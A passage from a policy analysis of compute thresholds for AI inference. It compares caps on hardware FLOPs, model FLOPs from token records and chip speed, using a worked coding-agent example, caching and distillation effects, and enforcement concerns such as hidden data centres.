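No such cushion exists for a rule about inference itself, and there are few precedents for one. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, looked at three sets of rules with compute thresholds and found that none attaches any obligation to inference:

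| Rules | Training threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOPs | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ FLOPs | Revoked |
| UK code of practice for frontier AI | Comparable, less prescriptive | Emerging, not a law |

The survey does not cover US state laws or the bills proposed in 2026, so it may have missed a legal definition of inference compute.

The EU deliberately left out inference. The European Commission's draft excluded activities that improve a model's capabilities at inference time, and gave the example of scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work in several steps. The Act itself refers to computation used before deployment.

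Ansari sees the same gap as Ord, since more inference can make up for less training. Ansari suggests that a capability that takes 10²⁶ training FLOPs when the model gets a single attempt might take only 10²⁴ with enough inference compute. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they are in line with Ord's estimates. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) also found that inference compute had weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. They still considered training compute the best measure available before a model's release, and recommended using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

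Training compute is also a poor guide to inference compute. The European Commission's worked examples include a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, using 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained using 7.5 × 10²² FLOPs. Only the first exceeds the lower threshold, even though the second needs about six times as many FLOPs per token at inference.

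### The same rules applied to inference

The existing rules were written for training, so they apply to inference only by analogy. The analogy is closest for recomputation. When a server recomputes deleted keys and values, the extra operations restore them without improving the answer, so by the Forum's reasoning they should not count.

The logs of coding agents that Zhu and colleagues collected show how much depends on this:

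| What a rule would count | Prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| Every prompt in full, as model FLOPs do | 54.9 billion |
| Everything the providers processed, by Casper and colleagues' principle | 2.27 billion |
| Each piece of new text once, leaving out recomputation | 0.43 billion |

The largest figure is 128 times the smallest. Casper and colleagues' principle is the strictest of the three for training, but here it gives a far lower count than model FLOPs because the providers did not reprocess most of the cached tokens.

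The analogy with training does not always hold, because the first calculation and the repeat belong to the same run in training, while at inference the first may have taken place the day before or for a different customer. A regulator who excluded recomputation would have to say how far back to look for the original, since without a cut-off a system prompt shared by a million users would count only once.

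Rejected draft tokens resemble the discarded work covered by the rules for counting training computation. The Frontier Model Forum's approach would exclude the computation on these tokens, while Casper and colleagues' would include it. In the example with five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 0.8, including it makes the target model's count 1.63 times as high.

The European Commission's example of 100 samples describes speculative decoding less well than it describes systems that generate 100 answers to a question and return the best one. Generating the other 99 answers helps improve the result, whereas rejected drafts are generated only to produce it faster. A rule that left out all discarded work would exclude both, and could miss 99% of the computation in the 100-answer system. The Commission's test for training, which is whether the work contributed to capability, would if applied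 here count the 99 answers but not the rejected drafts.

If a rule counted operations equally at any precision, a quantized model served in 4 bits would use as much of a limit per token as the same model in 16 bits. A rule that excluded the teacher in distillation would count only the student's own passes.

### The 30% margin

The European Commission's draft, like the Forum's brief, accepted approximations that changed the total by less than 5%. The final guidelines allow an overall error of up to 30% of the reported figure in either direction, because providers may have to estimate before training is complete.

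If a rule counted the tokens chips processed, an operator would have to know its cache hit rate precisely to stay within that margin. If the operator reported the coding agents' hit rate of 95.7%, the true rate would have to lie between 94.4% and 97.0%. In Zhu and colleagues' calculation, deleting caches after five minutes instead of an hour multiplied the processed prompt tokens by four.

A 30% margin could still work for inference if the rule specified what to count. An operator that logs its tokens can calculate model FLOPs to within a few per cent, regardless of caching.

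Letting providers choose their method would cause more trouble. The methods nearly agreed in one of the European Commission's draft examples, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, where the formula gave 1.98 × 10²² FLOPs and the chip-time estimate gave 2.1 × 10²². The final guidelines' examples assume 50% utilisation where a developer had not reported it. But an H100 running Llama-3-8B for a single user reaches at most about 0.5% utilisation during decoding, so assuming 50% would overstate the model FLOPs roughly a hundredfold.

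## What would a cap stated in FLOPs limit?

Suppose a law allowed an AI agent 10¹⁷ FLOPs for each job. A coding agent runs on a dense model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and works in 40 steps. In each step it writes 500 tokens, ending in a tool call, and the tool returns 1,500 tokens that the agent reads at the start of the next step. One operator could finish this job with less than a quarter of the allowance, while another operator running the same model and producing the same text would reach the limit in the 20th step.

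### Counting the job

Each token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOPs on the weights, plus about 2.6 million FLOPs (4 × 80 × 8,192) for every earlier token in the context. The final text is 90,000 tokens long, but the model processes only 88,500 of them because the last tool result arrives after the model's last step.

With full prefix reuse, each of those tokens goes through the model once, and on average it attends to half the final context:

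weights: 88,500 × 1.4 × 10¹¹ = 1.24 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

attention: 2.62 × 10⁶ × 88,500² / 2 = 1.03 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs

The total is about 2.3 × 10¹⁶.

If the server keeps the KV cache while the model writes but deletes it after each step, the first step processes 10,500 tokens, the second 12,500 and the last 88,500, for a total of 1.98 million. The weights take 2.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and attention takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷, for a total of about 4.3 × 10¹⁷. With no KV cache at all, the model must process the whole text so far, about 49,000 tokens on average, for each of the 20,000 tokens it writes, and the total is 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

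Speculative decoding changes the operation count only for the tokens that the model generates. With full prefix reuse, generating them takes 5.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs. In the earlier example with five drafted tokens, speculative decoding multiplied the operations for decoding by 1.63. The same ratio here would add 3.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, or 15% of the job's total.

The last column of the table shows how far the agent would get if it continued in the same pattern up to the cap. The student has the dimensions of Llama-3-8B and generates the same amount of text.

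| How the operator runs the job | FLOPs for 40 steps | Complete steps within 10¹⁷ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| No KV cache | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0 |
| Cache deleted after each step | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 19 |
| Full prefix reuse and speculative decoding | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ | 100 |
| Full prefix reuse | 2.3 × 10¹⁶ | 109 |
| 8-billion-parameter student, cache deleted after each step | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ | 48 |
| 8-billion-parameter student, full prefix reuse | 3.5 × 10¹⁵ | 289 |

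Without a KV cache, the 70-billion-parameter model would reach the cap after writing about 65 tokens. The distilled student model could finish the job even on the server that deletes its cache.

Even an operator with a good cache could exceed the legal cap by accident. Late in the job, one complete cache miss takes almost as many FLOPs as the whole job does with full reuse. If each of the last four steps missed the cache, the total would reach 1.06 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. On a server that deletes caches after five minutes, four slow test runs near the end would be enough to cause this.

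### Three places to set the limit

A regulator could limit the hardware FLOPs spent on a task, the model FLOPs calculated from a record of its text, or the speed and number of the chips. The four techniques affect each of these differently. The first two columns use the cap of 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and the second assumes that repeated context counts once:

| Technique | Hardware FLOPs per task | Model FLOPs from the token record | Chip time |
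|---|---|---|---|
| Full prefix reuse | 109 steps instead of 19 | No effect | Up to 19 times as many jobs |
| Speculative decoding | 100 steps instead of 109 | No effect | More jobs with few users, fewer with very many |
| 4-bit arithmetic | No direct effect, but 246 steps if operations count by bit length | The same as for hardware FLOPs | Up to 4 times as many jobs on a B200 |
| 8-billion-parameter student | 289 steps instead of 109 | 289 steps instead of 109 | Up to 6.5 times as many jobs |

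### Capping hardware FLOPs per task

A cap on hardware FLOPs would mainly reward operators for keeping caches longer, which takes memory but no arithmetic. It would also reward them for doing work before the job starts. For example, an operator that had already prefilled the job's first 10,000 tokens for someone else would save about 7% of the full-reuse total. Operators would also have a reason to switch off speculative decoding, even though it often saves electricity and gets the answer to the user sooner.

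Counting padding can reverse that last incentive. For a lone user on H100s, each decoding pass multiplies 64 rows to produce one token. If the law counted padding, the job with full prefix reuse would take about 2.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and exceed the cap. With speculative decoding, the model would need about 5,400 passes to write its 20,000 tokens, and the total would fall to about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, within the cap. A regulator therefore has to decide whether padding counts before anyone can tell whether the rule encourages or discourages speculative decoding.

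The law would also need to define a task. The operator that deletes its cache after each step could stay within the cap by declaring the job as five separate tasks. Many services also pass a request through several models, such as one that plans, one that writes and one that checks the result. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) raised this problem for training thresholds. It was unclear under the rules whether to count one model or every model in the system, and a system may exceed a threshold that each of its models stays under.

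An inspector checking a hardware total would need to know which tokens came from the cache, how many drafted tokens the target model rejected, how full each batch was, and how the operator divided the FLOPs of a shared pass among users. Because some of this depends on other customers' traffic, the same job might meet the cap one day and exceed it the next.

### Capping model FLOPs from the token record

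Under this design, the operator keeps a record of the text, and a formula converts it into FLOPs for the model in use. The rule has to specify how to count context that goes into the model more than once. Counting repeated context once gives 2.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs for the job, which matches the hardware total with full prefix reuse. Counting the full context at every call gives 4.3 × 10¹⁷, which matches the hardware total with no reuse. Under either rule, every operator gets the same figure for the job, regardless of how its servers ran it.

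Counting the full context at every call would encourage developers to build agents that take fewer, larger steps and run their tests less often. If the agent did the same work in 80 steps of half the size, the count would double to 8.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, although the text would not be any longer. Counting each token only once avoids this incentive.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, ran coding agents under a limit that charges for repeated context once. They used 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs with tests that show whether a fix works. Each run had an allowance of 12,000 or 24,000 "logical tokens", which the agent's software recorded in a ledger:

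- The agent's own output costs as many tokens as the provider reports.
- New instructions and tool results cost the number of tokens that a standard tokenizer finds in them. If the tokenizer fails, the ledger charges one token for every four characters.
- Text already in the history costs nothing when the software sends it to the model again.
- Before each call, the software limits the length of the answer to what remains of the allowance, or to a lower limit for that stage of the work.

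The researchers recorded the provider's figures for input, output and cached tokens separately, so a cache hit could not let an agent do more work. Under these rules, the 40-step job counts as 90,000 logical tokens on any serving stack. If the ledger counted each call's full prompt, the total would be 1.98 million.

The limit affected some agents much more than others. The table gives the share of runs that fixed the bug, in two separate sets of runs:

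| Set of runs | How the agent worked | 12,000 tokens | 24,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Started on the fix directly | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| First | Planned first, without seeing the bug report | 36.2% | 51.2% |
| Second | Started on the fix directly | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| Second | Planned first, with the bug report | 45.6% | 82.5% |

Doubling the 12,000-token allowance did not help agents that started directly, because they used only about 6,300 tokens on average in the first set, which is below both limits. Agents that planned with the bug report in view did far better with the larger allowance. With the smaller one, about 70% of their runs had hit the limit, and many never started working on the fix.

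Zhang and colleagues treat the second set as supporting evidence because their plan required valid results from all 1,200 runs, and one run produced none. Also, 35 of the 40 tasks came from a single project, Django. Still, the gap of 30 percentage points at 24,000 tokens is large. Their ledger excludes the serving stack from the count, but agents with the same allowance can achieve very different results.

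A ledger in tokens also doesn't give an exact FLOP count, and Zhang and colleagues say that physical computation needs to be measured separately. Nine jobs of 10,000 tokens would add as much to the ledger as one of 90,000, but they would take about 40% fewer FLOPs because each token would have less context to attend to. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same answer may count as more tokens with one model than with another. A regulator could solve the first problem by applying the attention formula at each token's position. Counting everyone's tokens with the same tokenizer would solve the second, but would make the FLOP figure less exact.

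Under such a cap, operators can decide whether to use caching and speculative decoding based only on speed and cost. Quantization doesn't change the FLOP count either, unless the regulator weights operations by bit length or the quantized model produces longer outputs. Distilled models and mixtures of experts still have an advantage, so operators have an incentive to use small or sparse models and keep answers short.

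An inspector would need the model's dimensions and a complete record of its tokens, including reasoning that users never see and discarded answers. Ansari surveyed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four already provide part of this record by reporting token use for each request, with separate figures for reasoning and cached tokens. Ansari excluded draft-model accounting because no provider offered it and at most one academic source discussed it. An inspector would need draft-model figures to enforce a cap on hardware FLOPs, but not one on model FLOPs.

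Providers bill from today's usage records, so they have no reason to leave tokens out, but a cap would give them one. The inspector would also need evidence that the declared model produced the text, since an operator could run a large model and report a small one. Ansari found no monitoring or verification method that would be adequate against an operator with the resources of a state. Users could also cheat by spreading one job over many accounts.

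*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, proposes a simpler rule. Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget that anyone can set for a single call, and inspectors would check signed interface specifications and audit logs. Developers of open-weight models, which others run on their own machines, would state the budget in the model's documentation instead. The declaration is worth requiring because it would tell evaluators how much reasoning to allow when they test a model for dangerous abilities. But it would not limit the total compute a job uses, because a job can make many calls. The agent in the example never writes more than 500 tokens in a call, whether it takes 40 steps or 4,000.

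Caparelli Piochi also notes that an agent's task can involve hundreds of calls, and warns that total inference can far exceed the model's training compute. That may be true of a popular service as a whole, but a single job of this kind uses far less compute than training. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, enough for 280 million of these jobs with full prefix reuse.

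### Capping speed or chip time

Some proposals limit how fast a system may compute. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements on AI or for ways to verify them. Two of these set a maximum speed: *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's Keep the Future Human. Both would also require a licence above a lower speed. The numbers of chips in brackets assume the H100's peak of 835 trillion FLOP/s:

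| Proposal | Licence required above | Prohibited above |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (120 H100s) | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (12,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (1,200 H100s) | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (120,000 H100s) |

A cap on FLOP/s limits how many jobs can run at once, but it does not stop any particular job, because a slower system can do the same work in more time. If the agent writes 100 tokens per second and its tools respond immediately, the job takes a little over 200 seconds and averages about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A cluster at Aguirre's limit could run nearly 900,000 such agents at once and finish about 4,400 jobs per second, if its arithmetic units were never idle. Without prefix reuse, it would finish about 230 per second. The amount of work possible under the limit therefore still depends on the serving stack, though the limit now applies to all the agents together.

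In practice Aguirre's limit applies to the cluster's total speed, so idle arithmetic units count toward it as much as busy ones do, and operators have a strong reason to keep them busy. They would batch more requests and use speculative decoding whenever the chips had spare capacity. A cap on hardware FLOPs would encourage the opposite. Operators would also replace old chips with ones that read memory faster, since the limit does not count memory speed.

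The number format matters more here than in the other two designs. Reaching 10²⁰ FLOP/s takes about 44,000 B200s at their 16-bit peak but about 11,000 at their 4-bit peak. If the regulator rated every chip at its 16-bit speed, an operator that switched to 4-bit arithmetic could get up to four times as much work from the same 44,000 chips. If the regulator rated chips at their speed in the format being used, that operator would have to shut down three-quarters of them. Weighting operations by bit length would at least keep the permitted number of chips the same in every format.

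Of the three designs, this one is the easiest to inspect, because an inspector needs only the number and type of chips and a description of how they are connected. The limit also applies whatever the chips are doing. Ord distinguishes inference for outside users from inference that a laboratory uses inside a larger training programme. A limit on the cluster would cover both kinds, but a cap on customers' tasks would miss the second.

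The difficulty is deciding which chips belong to one system. Training a large model needs fast links between chips, so the boundary of a training cluster is fairly clear, but agents can work together by exchanging text, which needs hardly any bandwidth. An operator with 900,000 agents could double that number by running 900,000 in each of two buildings and have them send each other messages. The two buildings might count as one system under Aguirre's causal definition, but an inspector who only counted the chips in each would not notice.

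### What a counter on the chip can distinguish

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II*, describe a tamper-resistant processor that would monitor each AI chip and count its FLOPs, using the chip's performance counters, the code it runs or its power use. When a chip sends data to another, the processor attaches a log with a separate entry for each contributing chip, so that work isn't counted twice when results go back and forth. Such a counter could show how much arithmetic the chips did and which of them exchanged data, but the total alone would not distinguish rejected drafts from accepted ones, a recomputed prefix from a new one, or one user's tokens from another's in the same batch. The log also includes everything the chip has done since it was last switched on, because any of that work might have influenced the data it sends. On a shared server, the log for each answer would therefore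 include the work done for every earlier customer. Petrie and Aarne also concede that the log might miss work on messages that a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a reasoning trace. To separate these cases, the operator would have to declare each operation and the data it used, and the processor would check the declarations by recomputing a random sample. Someone would still have to decide which declared operations count.

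### A coarse limit with a wide margin

A supporter of a cap could accept all of this and reply that the limit doesn't need to be precise. If dangerous projects take vastly more computation than ordinary ones, a regulator can set the cap far above ordinary use and ignore the serving stack. A cap of 10²¹ FLOPs would allow every version of the 40-step job, even the one with no KV cache. It would stop a project that ran the job 45,000 times with full prefix reuse, if the law counted all the runs as one task.

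Under Aguirre's proposal in Keep the Future Human, the speed at which a cluster becomes illegal is 100 times the speed at which it needs regular permission to continue. Developers could avoid the strictest liability rules by staying at least ten times below the caps. An international agency could also lower the limits to make up for better algorithms, or raise them if systems proved safe.

The objection is that the margin has to cover both the most and the least efficient serving stacks. Let U be the largest job the regulator wants everyone to be able to run, and D the smallest project it wants to stop, both in FLOPs for the 70-billion-parameter model with full prefix reuse. If the pattern of the example holds, an operator that deletes its cache after each step needs about 19U for the permitted job, so a cap on hardware FLOPs must be at least that high. An operator with a student model that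 is just as good at the dangerous work needs only D/6.5 for the prohibited project, so the cap must be lower than that. Both conditions can hold only if D is more than about 125 times U. If someone finds a further tenfold saving, D has to be more than about 1,250 times U.

This is easier if a rule fixes how FLOPs are counted. If the cap applies to model FLOPs and repeated context counts once, the factor of 19 disappears and D has to be only 6.5 times U. The remaining factor comes from distillation, and no rule about tokens removes it. Counting the teacher's training, as Aguirre does, would not help, because it adds the same amount to a short job as to a long one.

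Nobody has measured D for any real danger, so it is hard to say whether the gap is wide enough. For the coding job alone, no cap can stop the efficient operator from finishing the 40 steps and still let the operator that deletes its cache finish them. The operator that deletes its cache would reach such a cap in its eighth step, and raising the cap until it could finish would allow the efficient operator about 260 steps.

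Lowering the limit as methods improve would help, but it requires a reliable measure of that improvement. Hooker argues that fixed thresholds suit quantities that hardly change from year to year, such as babies' birth weights, and that the relation between compute and performance changes too fast for them. Hooker would instead use thresholds that adjust automatically, for example by selecting the top 5% to 10% of each year's models on an index of several measures. A similar rule for inference would still single out the largest jobs, but it would not hold the agents' abilities steady. If every operator became ten times as efficient and used the savings for longer jobs, the threshold in FLOPs would stay the same while the jobs below it became ten times as long.

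A lower limit is also harder to enforce, because smaller clusters become illegal. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to manage this at known facilities, where they can monitor every chip. Hidden facilities are harder to find. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can usually detect. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, and the figure of 10,000 comes from a single analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if someone deliberately conceals them.

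Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 120,000 H100s, which would be hard to hide. If an agency cut the limit tenfold to offset a gain in efficiency, it would correspond to about 12,000, close to the size at which satellites begin to miss data centres. The agency could therefore make roughly one such cut before it began to miss some of the clusters it was supposed to control. Replacing the 70-billion-parameter model with an equally capable distilled student would require most of that cut.
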